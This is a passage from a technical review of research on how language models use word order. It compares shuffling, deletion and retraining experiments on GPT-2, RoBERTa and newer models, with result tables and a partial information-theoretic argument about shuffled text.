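Khandelwal and colleagues recognized this and called their measured losses "upper bounds" that would probably shrink if the model had trained on disturbed text. As an example, they cut the context of their already trained newspaper model to 13 tokens, and its perplexity rose by 25%. A year earlier, Chelba and colleagues had trained a similar network with only 13 tokens of context from the start, and its perplexity was only about 8% higher than with unlimited context. The two networks also differed in other details of training. If the comparison is roughly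 fair, though, about two thirds of the 25% rise occurred because the model hadn't been trained to work with so little context.

A large drop in performance after shuffling is harder to interpret than a small one. If shuffling distant text leaves a trained model's predictions unchanged, that model was probably not relying on the order. But the order might still contain useful information that a different model, or the same one with more training, could learn to use.

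### Training a new model for each kind of damage

The remedy is to train on the altered text as well as test on it, as Saleh and colleagues did with shuffled dialogues and Hessel and Schofield did with BERT. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, did this systematically for autoregressive models. For each way of altering the earlier text, they trained a new model with the GPT-2 architecture on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. A model always trained with shuffled text in that part of its input is used to the shuffling, so if it still predicts less well than an ordinary model, the difference should be due to missing information.

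They measured what they call usable information. In ordinary information theory, one thing is informative about another if it narrows down the possibilities, however hard the necessary calculation may be. A hashed password, which is a code computed from the password, may in theory identify the password almost completely, yet no practical program can work backwards from it. Usable information counts only what a given type of model can extract. It is the difference between the lowest loss such a model can reach without the text and the lowest it can reach with it. (Loss here is the natural logarithm of perplexity.)

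Each input had 512 altered tokens followed by 512 intact ones, and the models predicted the intact part. O'Connor and Andreas scored the first 256 of these predictions separately from the last 256. The first group is called nearby below, because the altered text is at most 256 tokens away, and the second is called distant. For comparison, they trained one model with the earlier 512 tokens in normal order and one without them. The share of usable information lost is then:

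share lost = (loss with altered text − loss with full text) / (loss without the earlier text − loss with full text)

In an invented example, a model's loss is 3.40 without the earlier text and 3.20 with it in normal order (perplexities of about 30.0 and 24.5), so the earlier text lowers the loss by 0.20. If a model trained with shuffled earlier text has a loss of 3.28, the share of that benefit lost is (3.28 − 3.20)/(3.40 − 3.20) = 0.08/0.20, or 40%. A share of 0% means that the altered text is as useful as the original, and 100% means that it is no better than having no earlier text.

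The percentages refer only to the benefit of the earlier text. A model that lost 100% of that benefit would still have all the intact text, and might predict nearly as well as before if the earlier text had helped little.

### What the retrained models lost

| Change to the earlier text | Share lost, nearby | Share lost, distant |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Three-word groups shuffled across the whole text | 31% | 50% |
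| Three-word groups shuffled within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Words shuffled within each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Whole sentences reordered | 17% | 14% |
| Text replaced with an older passage | 55% | 69% |
| Only named entities kept | 39% | 31% |

Fully shuffled text, a bag of up to 512 tokens, kept 59% of the original's value for nearby predictions but only 16% for distant ones. Keeping words together in groups of three, even with the groups shuffled throughout the text, reduced the distant loss from 84% to 50%. Local order therefore mattered a lot, even for predictions more than 256 tokens later.

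Shuffling whole sentences caused much smaller losses, 17% for nearby text and 14% for distant text. Shuffling the words within each sentence but keeping the sentences in order caused a 55% loss for distant text. What a model got from text several hundred tokens back therefore depended more on the order of words within sentences than on the order of the sentences.

Replacing the earlier text with an older passage tests whether its particular words matter or only its topic. For nearby predictions, the replacement caused a 55% loss, more than shuffling did, so the particular words mattered. For distant predictions, it caused a 69% loss, less than shuffling did, so a different passage in normal order was more useful to the model than the original words in random order. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model treats distant text as a bag of words.

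In a second set of experiments, O'Connor and Andreas deleted words but kept the remaining ones in order. The loss for nearby predictions was 20% when they kept only nouns and 13% when they kept nouns and verbs. When they kept all the content words and nothing else, distant predictions became slightly better than with the full text. Deleting words can't add information, since an ideal model could learn to ignore unhelpful words. They attribute the gain to overfitting, in which a model given the full text also learns accidental patterns in its training data that don't hold for new text.

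The formula is accurate only if each model has reached the lowest loss possible for its type, and the content-word result shows that at least one had not. Some of the 84% lost to full shuffling may also come from the difficulty of training one network to read both scrambled and normal text. For the same reason, small differences between rows, such as 14% and 16%, mean little.

### The figure in the abstract

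The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than 15% for several very destructive changes to both nearby and distant text, including shuffling the words within sentences and deleting everything except nouns. The detailed results only partly support this. In nearby text, shuffling within three-word groups caused a 14% loss, and keeping only nouns and verbs caused a 13% loss. Reordering sentences in distant text caused a 14% loss. But keeping only nouns in nearby text caused a 20% loss, and shuffling all the words within each sentence in distant text caused a 55% loss. The 15% figure is therefore right for some mild changes in word order and some deletions, but not for shuffling in general, and certainly not for a bag of words.

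O'Connor and Andreas conclude that the detailed grammar and statements in long contexts are not the main reason those contexts help. The deletion results support this, because a list of nouns and verbs gives little information about who did what to whom. The shuffling results support a narrower claim, that most of the benefit comes from the content words and the local order around them.

### What the intact text leaves untested

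In nearly every prediction, the words just before the predicted one were in their normal order, because only the first few tokens after the boundary directly followed altered text. The experiment therefore does not show how the models used word order within the current sentence. A model could predict just as well when earlier paragraphs are shuffled and still depend completely on whether the last three words were "man bites dog" or "dog bites man". Whitammer and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by treating the order of the last few tokens as unknown. When they weighted all orders equally, GPT-2's predictions became much worse.

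The intact text can also make the earlier text redundant. By 300 tokens past the boundary, a model has read about a dozen normal sentences, which usually repeat the topic and the main names. As in the dialogue experiments, an average over all tokens can also hide a misreading that affects only a few of them.

A model retrained on shuffled text may also have learned to infer parts of the original order or to rely on clues that an ordinary model doesn't use. Its loss shows how much information a network of this type can get from shuffled text, but not necessarily how an ordinary GPT-2 uses normal text.

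### The same changes without retraining

O'Connor and Andreas also ran the older kind of test, in which a model is trained on normal text and given altered text only afterwards. Deleting whole classes of words did great damage in this test, although models retrained on altered text had managed well with only nouns and verbs. Nouns alone contain much of the information a model needs, but a model trained only on ordinary articles can't use them in that form. So the harm that Khandelwal and colleagues measured when they deleted words was probably due in part to the altered text being unlike the training text.

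By contrast, shuffling the words within groups of three, or shuffling the groups within a sentence, did the least damage to nearby predictions, even in a model that had never trained on such text. The models could evidently handle small changes in word order without training on them, so it matters less here whether a model is trained on the altered text or only tested on it. For deletions, a test-time result alone would be misleading.

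### Longer contexts

In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters that read up to 8,192 tokens of a book at a time. They shuffled up to 6,000 tokens at the beginning and left at least the last 2,000 intact. Overall perplexity barely changed. It fell slightly when they shuffled the distant text and rose slightly when they replaced that text with a passage from another book.

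The distant text could not have mattered much in any order, because adding it had not improved overall perplexity. One likely reason is that only the top two of the network's 22 layers could attend to the whole text, while the others could attend only to nearby tokens.

The average also masked an effect of distant word order on some tokens. Sun and colleagues looked separately at tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, such as the name of a character who returns after several pages. The model predicted these tokens worse when the distant text was shuffled (perplexity 172), and almost equally badly when it was replaced with text from another book (174). The shuffled text still contained the name, so a model that treated distant text as a bag of words should have done clearly better with it than with the wrong book, but this model did only slightly better. The network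 apparently needed the surrounding words in their normal places to copy a rare word from far back.

When the model reads a word in several pieces, as with "Trocadero", shuffling was also slightly worse than replacement for the later pieces, such as "cade" and "ro". The researchers shuffled tokens, which scatters these pieces, so this result partly reflects broken words. In one passage, the heading "Chapter IV" stood 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When the researchers changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10. Distant text could thus strongly affect the prediction of a single token without visibly changing the average loss.

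### Tests on larger models in 2025 and 2026

More recent work with larger models has found no sharp limit at 50 tokens. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to study texts in seven languages, from novels and news to spontaneous speech. The models predicted 30 tokens from the middle of each document, given an amount of preceding text that doubled at each step up to 1,024 tokens. At each step, they received this text once in normal order and once with all its tokens shuffled. Barenholtz measured how much more each additional token lowered perplexity in the ordered version than in the shuffled one.

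This advantage fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the distance in tokens, and was still positive near 1,000 tokens in all ten collections of text. A token 500 places back contributed about a tenth as much as one 50 places back. The range from 100 to 1,000 places back has ten times as many tokens as the range from 10 to 100, so the two ranges contributed about equally in total.

However, the measure doesn't isolate the order of the distant text. Shuffling also scrambled the words right next to the predicted passage, and revealing more text mixed distant words in with the recent ones. A model that treats distant text as a bag of words, but can use it only when the recent sentence is intact, would also gain more from extra distant text in the ordered version.

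A second experiment in the same paper tests the question more directly. Barenholtz shuffled only the tokens within one band of distances, such as 65 to 128 tokens back, and left everything nearer intact. Keeping the band in its normal order still helped at every distance, but the benefit fell more steeply, roughly as 1/d^1.3, and faster still at the far end. At that rate, each doubling of the distance covers twice as many tokens but contributes about a fifth less than the doubling before it. The effect of distant word order fades gradually, and beyond 50 tokens it may have been too small to stand out in the charts of 2018 and 2020. The larger models may also use distant word order better than the earlier ones did.

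Reordering whole sentences again hurt prediction only at short range, and the harm had almost disappeared by about 100 tokens. Keeping sentences intact, in whatever order, helped over a much longer range. O'Connor and Andreas likewise found, by a different method, that reordering sentences did far less harm than shuffling words.

Barenholtz did not retrain the models, so their disadvantage on shuffled text again reflects both lost information and unfamiliar input. Shuffling tokens rather than whole words made the input even less familiar. As a control, Barenholtz repeated the main test on sequences of random tokens and found almost no difference between the original and shuffled versions. This rules out an effect of context length alone, but not an effect of unfamiliarity, because a random sequence is just as unfamiliar before shuffling as after.

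*Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) reports a much smaller effect in a test on scientific papers. Shuffling 1% of the tokens, over distances of up to 1,000 tokens, raised a model's perplexity from 3.688 by only 0.02. But the other 99% of the tokens stayed in place, so almost every prediction still had normal text around it. The result shows that the model tolerates occasional misplaced tokens, which a model that relied heavily on order could also do.

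Chen and colleagues, who had large models extract answers from shuffled reasoning chains, also tested a condition similar to the three-word groups, in which they shuffled the words within each line but kept the lines in order. GPT-OSS answered 62.2% of the mathematics problems correctly when words were shuffled across the whole chain, 90.6% when they were shuffled only within lines, and 91.3% when the chain was intact. On programming problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 27.2%, 65.7% and 63.5% in the same three conditions. Both models therefore did about as well as with the intact chain when each line kept its own words, even though those words were out of order.

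OLMo-3.1, the smallest of the three, did almost as well on the mathematics problems (72% against 78%) but fell from 55.9% to 3.9% on programming. These models, too, had no training on shuffled chains, so OLMo's drop may come more from an inability to handle scrambled code than from a lack of information in it.

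## Models pretrained on shuffled sentences

RoBERTa could learn natural language inference from shuffled sentences and still do well on normal ones, but it had already been pretrained on a large amount of well-formed text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis: Order Word Matters Pre-training for Little* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues instead pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on shuffled sentences, then fine-tuned it on normal text. It did almost as well as a model pretrained on normal text.

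The researchers wanted to know why pretraining helps so much. Some earlier work had argued that BERT learns to analyse grammar much as older language software did, from parts of speech up to sentence structure. The rival explanation is that masked models mainly learn co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together, whatever their order.

### How they removed word order

All the models had RoBERTa's base design, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and the source text was 16 gigabytes of books and English Wikipedia. The versions differed as follows:

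- **Normal:** ordinary text.
- **Words shuffled:** the words of each sentence in a random order that left no word in its original place.
- **Runs shuffled:** the same, but with runs of two, three or four neighbouring words kept together.
- **Words shuffled across 512 tokens:** words mixed between neighbouring sentences.
- **Frequency only:** words drawn at random from the whole collection according to how common they are, which destroys co-occurrence as well as order.
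- **No position vectors:** ordinary text, but a model without position vectors in either pretraining or fine-tuning.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned a network with random weights and no pretraining. The fine-tuning tasks came from GLUE and PAWS. In PAWS, a model decides whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning, and the answer often depends on word order.

The table gives accuracy on four of the tasks and the average shortfall on seven. The last column shows the percentage of pretraining's benefit that each version kept. Normal pretraining raised average accuracy by 21.3 points over no pretraining, so a version that raised it by half as much would get 50%.

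| Pretraining | MNLI | QQP | RTE | PAWS | Average shortfall | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 91.3 | 73.6 | 94.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Four-word runs shuffled | 83.8 | 91.4 | 70.9 | 94.3 | 1.3 | 94% |
| Words shuffled | 82.6 | 91.0 | 68.5 | 89.7 | 3.3 | 84% |
| Words shuffled across 512 tokens | 77.6 | 90.2 | 56.1 | 77.3 | 9.9 | 54% |
| No position vectors | 63.4 | 87.8 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 17.7 | 17% |
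| Frequency only | 71.9 | 85.6 | 53.7 | 58.6 | 18.6 | 13% |
| None | 65.7 | 81.5 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 21.3 | 0% |

Shuffling the words of every sentence lowered the average score by only 3.3 points. Even on PAWS, the score fell by less than 5 points, whereas the model without position vectors did hardly better than one with no pretraining. The averages leave out CoLA, the grammaticality task, because its results varied too much between runs. On CoLA, the normal model's correlation with the right answers was 0.52, with a spread of 0.21, and the word-shuffled model's was 0.31.

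### The case for co-occurrence

These results are strong evidence that co-occurrence statistics explain most of the benefit of pretraining. The frequency-only model kept only 13% of the benefit, even though it had the same architecture, vocabulary and fine-tuning data as the others, so none of these three factors can be the main source. Shuffling words only within each sentence, which keeps them together, raised the figure to 84%. Real word order accounts for at most the remaining 16%, and for about the same share on PAWS, which was built to require word order.

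Sinha and colleagues also point out that BERT resembles word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector per word by predicting words from their neighbours. BERT differs in that it splits words into pieces, uses the whole sentence as context instead of a few neighbours, replaces a simple product of vectors with attention layers, and uses more data and computing power. None of these changes requires grammar, so a masked model could be a much more powerful way of learning which words go together.

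One objection is that a model might reconstruct the original word order of shuffled sentences and learn grammar from it. The researchers reply that the model could at best infer the most likely order, while grammar concerns the actual one. A model that rearranged every scrambled "man bites dog" into "dog bites man" would have learned nothing about how order changes meaning. GPT-2 can put shuffled words back in order, but it learned from ordered text, so its success doesn't show that a model trained on shuffled sentences could do the same.

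They also conclude, more cautiously, that the tests may not require much linguistic ability. If so, the 84% reflects how little GLUE and PAWS demand as much as it reflects the effects of pretraining.

### Where did the model learn to use order?

The word-shuffled model could not have scored 89.7 on PAWS from a bag of words, so it must have used word order. But it was fine-tuned on normal sentences, and the score doesn't show whether it learned to use order during fine-tuning or before. On tasks such as QQP, it may never have needed order.

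To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning sentences, then tested the models on normal sentences. Each cell gives two scores, the first after fine-tuning on normal text and the second after fine-tuning on shuffled text.

| Task | Normal pretraining | Word-shuffled pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5 / 89.3 | 89.1 / 87.8 |
| MNLI | 86.1 / 83.0 | 82.6 / 79.9 |
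| MRPC | 89.1 / 79.7 | 86.0 / 82.5 |
| RTE | 73.6 / 57.9 | 68.5 / 65.7 |
| PAWS | 94.5 / 72.0 | 89.7 / 73.3 |
| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 52.4 / 0.0 | 31.1 / 24.5 |

On QNLI, word order in the fine-tuning sentences made little difference, which suggests that the task depends little on it. On PAWS, the word-shuffled model lost 16 points, so much of its ability to use word order there came from fine-tuning. The normal model lost more than the word-shuffled one on every task in the table. The researchers suggest that the normal model represented shuffled and normal sentences very differently, so that what it learned from one did not carry over to the other.

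The model trained only on shuffled sentences scored higher on normal PAWS pairs (73.3) than on shuffled ones (63.2). A bag-of-words model would have scored the same on both. This hints that the model learned something about word order without any ordered training text, but the evidence is weak because the 73.3 score varied by 7 points between runs and the researchers used normal sentences to decide when to stop training.

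Fine-tuning can make up for missing knowledge of word order only if there is enough data. In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how quickly the models learned each task from samples of 64 to 10,000 examples. The normal model always learned most efficiently. Its lead was large on RTE, CoLA and PAWS, and on PAWS it shrank as the number of examples grew. Normal pretraining had therefore taught the model something useful about order, though the final scores after full fine-tuning show little of it.

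The researchers saved the normal model at intervals during pretraining and compared its task scores with those of the fully trained shuffled models. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 25 passes through the text, but on some tasks normal word order gave an advantage only after 30 to 50 passes.

### Order that survives the shuffling

Ravishankar and colleagues replied that the shuffled text still contained some information about order, mainly in the word pieces. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in sequence. If a tokenizer splits "unhappily" into "un", "happi" and "ly", then "happi" still stands between "un" and "ly" wherever the word ends up. To predict a hidden "happi", a model should use the tokens immediately before and after it, and it needs the position vectors to find them. It can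 therefore learn to use position even from sentences whose words are in random order.

Some neighbouring words also stay together by chance. In a purely random shuffle of n words, any given pair of neighbours stays together in the right order with probability 1/n, which is 5% for a 20-word sentence and 20% for a five-word one. The rule that no word may keep its place makes this more likely in very short sentences. "Dog bites man" has only two permitted shuffles, "bites man dog" and "man dog bites". Each contains one original pair, and neither contains "man bites", the pair that would reverse the meaning.

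Even the length of a sentence provides a clue, since some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones. To isolate this effect, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on 100,000 sentences and measured how similar the learned position vectors were to each other. In a model that has learned about distance, nearby positions have related vectors. This pattern was weaker but still present when they shuffled tokens instead of words, which removes the leak through word pieces. It disappeared when they filled each sentence with random words from the whole collection, and came back when they drew those words mostly from one half of the vocabulary for short sentences and from the other half for long ones.

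In the printed samples of the shuffled text, capital letters and punctuation moved with their words, which leaves another clue to the original order. In "seeds and species of poisonous, "Datura" their are All flowers. especially", the capital in "All" and the period in "flowers." still show which words began and ended the original sentence.

Sinha and colleagues had themselves checked for another possible leak. They had shuffled every sentence with the same random seed, so nearly all sentences of the same length were rearranged in the same way, and a model might have learned to reverse it. They pretrained another model on text shuffled with varied seeds. Its scores were much the same on most tasks, though 2 points higher on PAWS and much higher on CoLA. This check may be less thorough than it sounds, because the paper in one place describes the seeds as different for every sentence, but in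 another as different only for each of about five sections of the text.

The shuffled model learned from these clues. Ravishankar and colleagues recorded which token each of its attention heads weighted most heavily, and found that it tended to be an adjacent token, even in the first layer. The model without position vectors had a more even pattern.

They also tried giving position vectors to that model just before fine-tuning. This didn't help on four of five GLUE tasks. The fifth, MNLI, improved slightly, but random noise had a similar effect, so the gain probably had nothing to do with position. Fine-tuning alone was evidently not enough for a network to learn to use position vectors. The word-shuffled model had already learned to use them in pretraining, which helps to explain how it could learn real word order so well from the PAWS examples.

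Their probe results support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. On normal sentences, the probe that predicts which of two words came first was right 65 to 72% of the time for the word-shuffled model, compared with about 81% for the normal one. Another probe, which estimated each word's position in the sentence, explained 60% of the variation for the word-shuffled model, 68% for the normal one and 3% for the one without position vectors.

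Ravishankar and colleagues take this as evidence that shuffled models contain word order information. The models do contain it, but any model with position vectors receives the order of a test sentence as part of its input, so the probes don't show that the shuffled models had learned how English words are normally arranged. An untrained network with position vectors would have been a useful comparison.

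### Why removing position vectors did more damage

Pretraining on normal text without position vectors was much worse than pretraining on shuffled text with them. This doesn't show that a bag of words is nearly useless, because the model without position vectors had two other handicaps. It couldn't learn word order during fine-tuning either, and it had no information about where one sentence ended and the next began. The model pretrained with words shuffled across 512 tokens had only the second of these handicaps. Its average shortfall was 9.9 points, about halfway between those of the word-shuffled model (3.3) and the model without position vectors (17.7).

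The masked training task creates another difficulty for models without position information. At the usual masking rate of 15%, a text of 512 tokens has about 77 masked tokens. A model without position information makes the same prediction for all of them, so it can only predict which words are missing from the text as a whole. A model with position information that is trained on shuffled sentences can at least identify which sentence each masked token belongs to.

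Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, used an artificial language to test the effect of the number of missing words. Because they knew the rules that generated its sentences, they could calculate the true probability of each missing word, first given the order of the remaining words and then given only the bag. With one word missing, the two sets of probabilities were almost the same, and small BERT-type models did about equally well with and without position vectors. With more words missing, the model with position vectors stayed close to the probabilities for ordered text, while the model without them stayed close to the probabilities for the bag.

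The language had a fixed word order, and the researchers warn that the result may not carry over to natural languages with more flexible word order. But a survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), reports that small masked models trained on real text also predict about as well without position vectors as with them when few words are masked. Much of the damage that Haviv and colleagues found when they trained a masked model without position vectors may therefore depend on how many words it had to fill in at once.

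Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, found no clear sign that languages with freer word order need position vectors less. They trained RoBERTa-type models from scratch in Basque, English, Hebrew, Hungarian, Italian, Tamil and Turkish, with absolute position vectors, with relative ones and with none. The models without position information learned poorly in all seven languages.

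After fine-tuning, how much worse models did without position information depended more on the task than on the language. They were usually not far behind in sorting texts by topic, but did drastically worse in dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Even in Basque, which has a very flexible word order, their parsing score was 40 points lower than that of models with relative position vectors.

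The researchers caution that they used training settings developed for models with position information, which may have put the models without it at a disadvantage. A poorly trained model can also look unable to represent order. Probes generally failed to detect swapped neighbouring words in the models without position information, but they also failed on the English model with absolute position vectors and both Hebrew models with position information. Those three models had learned poorly in pretraining.

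### Tasks on which shuffled pretraining costs more

Ravishankar and colleagues also argued that GLUE was too easy to reveal what the shuffled models lacked. They fine-tuned the same models on WinoGrande and SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The scores are accuracy or F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Task | What the model decides | Normal | Words shuffled | Four-word runs shuffled | No position vectors |
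|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | Which name completes a statement about a text? | 73.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 23.8 |
| WSC | Whom does a pronoun refer to? | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.3 | 63.1 |
| CommitmentBank | Is the writer committed to a claim? | 88.2 | 79.7 | 87.9 | 63.5 |
| WinoGrande | Whom does a pronoun refer to? | 62.9 | 55.7 | 59.5 | 52.7 |
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question yes or no? | 77.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 66.0 |
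| WiC | Does a word have the same sense twice? | 67.4 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 55.4 |
| COPA | Which cause or effect is more plausible? | 61.6 | 59.7 | 60.8 | 55.6 |
| MultiRC | Which answers about a text are right? | 67.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 52.8 |

Word-shuffled pretraining lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points on the first six tasks, compared with 3.3 on GLUE and PAWS. On COPA and MultiRC, scores fell by only 1.75 points. The loss on MultiRC was larger by another measure, however, with the share of questions for which the model got every answer right falling from 21.9% to 15.0%.

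Word order can matter in the pronoun tasks. To work out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader must know that Sid did the explaining. Both names fit the other words equally well, so co-occurrence statistics help little. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were also filtered to remove examples that a model could solve by simple word associations.

The losses on the pronoun tasks are larger than they look. Guessing gives 50% on WinoGrande, so the normal model was only 12.9 points above chance, and shuffled pretraining removed more than half of that lead. On WSC, the word-shuffled model did no better than the model without position vectors or the frequency-only model, which scored 65.1. Keeping four-word runs intact almost closed the gap on PAWS but left a 9-point gap on ReCoRD, which seems to require longer stretches of normal text.

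Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that some tasks need more knowledge of word order than fine-tuning can provide. The scores support this for the amounts of fine-tuning data in these tasks, but they don't refute the claim that co-occurrence explains much of the models' performance. Even on the six more demanding tasks, the word-shuffled model kept about 60% of the normal model's lead over the model without position vectors, though part of that 60% may come from word order that remained after the shuffling.

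### Tests without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can hide what a model lacked after pretraining, so a more direct test is to have the pretrained model fill in a missing word. Sinha and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement this way. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. The models had to give the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

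On sentences of this kind from Wikipedia, the normal model was right 91% of the time and the word-shuffled model 59%. Keeping four-word runs intact raised accuracy only to 67%. The models differed even more in the probabilities they assigned. In the basic case, with one misleading noun, the normal model gave the correct verb form on average 25 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. The word-shuffled model gave little probability to either form, and the difference between them was less than a tenth of a point.

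In another agreement test, which used simple constructed sentences, the normal model scored 88% and the shuffled model 71%. In a third, which used sentences with random words substituted, both scored about 68%, but the results varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence.

Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, asked whether order matters equally for all kinds of words. They trained a small RoBERTa-type model and a small GPT-2-type model on about 10 million tokens of speech addressed to children. One version of the text had shuffled sentences, produced with the 2021 study's procedure. In another version, they kept the sentence structure but replaced the words around each verb with others of the same part of speech, so "You can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can eat your one when it's built".

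The researchers then tested the models on normal sentences, again without fine-tuning. The masked model had to fill in a missing verb, and the autoregressive model had to prefer the original sentence to one with a different verb. Both did worse after training on shuffled sentences than after training on replaced words. When the researchers repeated the experiment with nouns, the models did worse after training on replaced words, which loses co-occurrence. This reversal rules out the simple explanation that shuffling damages text more than replacement does.

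Shuffling reduced accuracy more for verbs such as "think" and "want" than for verbs for physical actions. In the GPT-2-type model, the drops were 9 points and 5 points, respectively. "Think" can occur with almost any topic, but it often introduces a clause, as in "I think he's asleep", so the structure of the surrounding text is a better clue to it than the vocabulary. Co-occurrence statistics may therefore explain a good deal about nouns and less about verbs. However, the test measures how well a model predicts words in normal sentences, and the models trained on shuffled text were not trained on those.

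### What a high syntax probe score is worth

The shuffled models scored surprisingly high on probes for grammar. Sinha and colleagues trained probes to recover the grammatical links between words from the models' vectors. They used a linear probe and a more flexible one with extra layers on two collections of English sentences, one from the web and one from newspapers. The table gives the percentage of words for which the probe found the right link.

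| Pretraining | Web, linear | Web, flexible | Newspapers, linear | Newspapers, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.3 | 80.4 | 66.5 | 87.0 |
| Four-word runs shuffled | 65.6 | 78.0 | 66.5 | 85.6 |
| Words shuffled | 56.2 | 69.3 | 57.2 | 79.4 |
| Frequency only | 65.7 | 74.2 | 57.3 | 80.1 |

On the web sentences, the linear probe did almost as well with the frequency-only model (65.7) as with the normal one (66.3). The frequency-only model had trained on random strings of words, so it could have learned only the grammar inside names and word pieces. Its score varied by about 7 points between runs, and on newspaper sentences it fell 9 points behind, though even 57% is high for a model with so little grammar to learn.

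A likely reason is that the probe learns much of the task itself. The test sentences are normal, and the model's vectors still contain each word's identity and position, so a probe can learn from thousands of labelled examples that "the" usually belongs to a noun shortly after it. When the researchers used a full parser instead of a simple probe, the differences nearly disappeared. On web sentences, the parser found 90.9% of the links with the normal model, 91.2% with the word-shuffled one and 90.5% with the frequency-only one.

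Probes are more informative on tasks where word identity doesn't help. Detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped requires information about which word sequences are normal. Probes did this correctly 82% of the time for the normal model, but only 58% for the word-shuffled model and 57% for the frequency-only one. But they recovered sentence length better from the word-shuffled model (88%) than from the normal one (79%).

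Ravishankar and colleagues found that the word-shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between adjacent words and did worse on longer links. This fits their explanation that the model learned about adjacency from word pieces and from word pairs that shuffling left intact.

A newer probe result is far more negative. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, used a probe that has to place grammatically linked words close together in space. It recovered 81.5% of the links in newspaper sentences from BERT and at least 76% from four other models trained on normal text, including two GPT-type models. It recovered only 9.3% from the word-shuffled RoBERTa. Linking the words of a 20-word sentence at random would recover about 10%.

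This probe is more restrictive than the 2021 probes, so it can learn less of the task by itself, which may explain part of the contrast. But the low score is hard to reconcile with evidence that the same model preserves position and favours neighbouring tokens, since many grammatical links in English join neighbours. The score was also about as low for the raw word vectors as for the later layers, although words alone usually give some clue to the grammatical links. Running the same probe on the normal and frequency-only RoBERTa models from the 2021 study would show whether the shuffling or something else in the setup produced the result.

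## Models trained on artificially reordered languages

Sinha and colleagues trained masked models on shuffled text and judged them mainly by how well they then handled normal text. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) instead trained autoregressive models from scratch on altered English and measured how well each model predicted new text altered in the same way. They were testing a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that languages no human could learn are as easy for language models to learn as real ones. The results also show which kinds of word order a GPT-type model learns easily.

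### Twelve altered versions of English

The training text was BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to match the amount of language available to a child. The researchers altered every sentence using one of the methods below, each illustrated with the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three tokens, "books", "he" and "lf".

| Alteration | What happens to each sentence | Example |
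|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order every time | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle (three versions) | One arbitrary order for all sentences with the same number of tokens | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle (three versions) | A fixed order within each window of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd | Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
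| Reversal (two versions) | All tokens backwards, or only those after a randomly placed marker | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Moved marker (two versions) | A singular or plural marker comes four tokens or four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books (marker) he lf . |

They trained the smallest GPT-2 design five times on each version, with 10 to 12 passes through the text each time. For comparison, they trained it on normal English and on English with the same markers in less disruptive places.

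Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, followed by the three fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles. Among the local shuffles, smaller windows gave lower perplexity. The even-odd order and windows of three tokens came closest to normal English, which had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The reversed versions were much closer to their control, and moving the marker made little difference to overall perplexity. Models without position vectors produced the same main findings, so the causal mask alone supplied enough information about order for these findings to appear.

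Models trained on a fixed shuffle learned that particular order. Each predicted its own shuffle better than the other fixed shuffles or random ones, although shuffling doesn't change which tokens a sentence contains. Models trained with moved markers also learned to predict the marker in the right place, though less strongly than when it directly followed the verb. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the altered rule both requires counting and separates the marker from its verb, so either could cause the difficulty.

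### Why random shuffling must raise perplexity

Kallini and colleagues describe the randomly shuffled sentences as "purely bags of words" and treat GPT-2's high perplexity on them as a sign that it struggles to learn such a language. But even a model that knew the true probability of every sentence would have a higher perplexity on the shuffled text than on the original text.

The cost of a sentence in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. This cost has two parts, one for which words the sentence contains and one for how they are arranged. For sentences of n distinct words, the ideal learner's average costs are:

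normal text: H(words) + H(order | words)

shuffled text: H(words) + log₂(n!)

H(words) is the uncertainty about the bag of words, which shuffling leaves unchanged. H(order | words) is the uncertainty about the order that remains once the bag is known. In shuffled text all n! arrangements are equally likely, so identifying one costs log₂(n!) bits. Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

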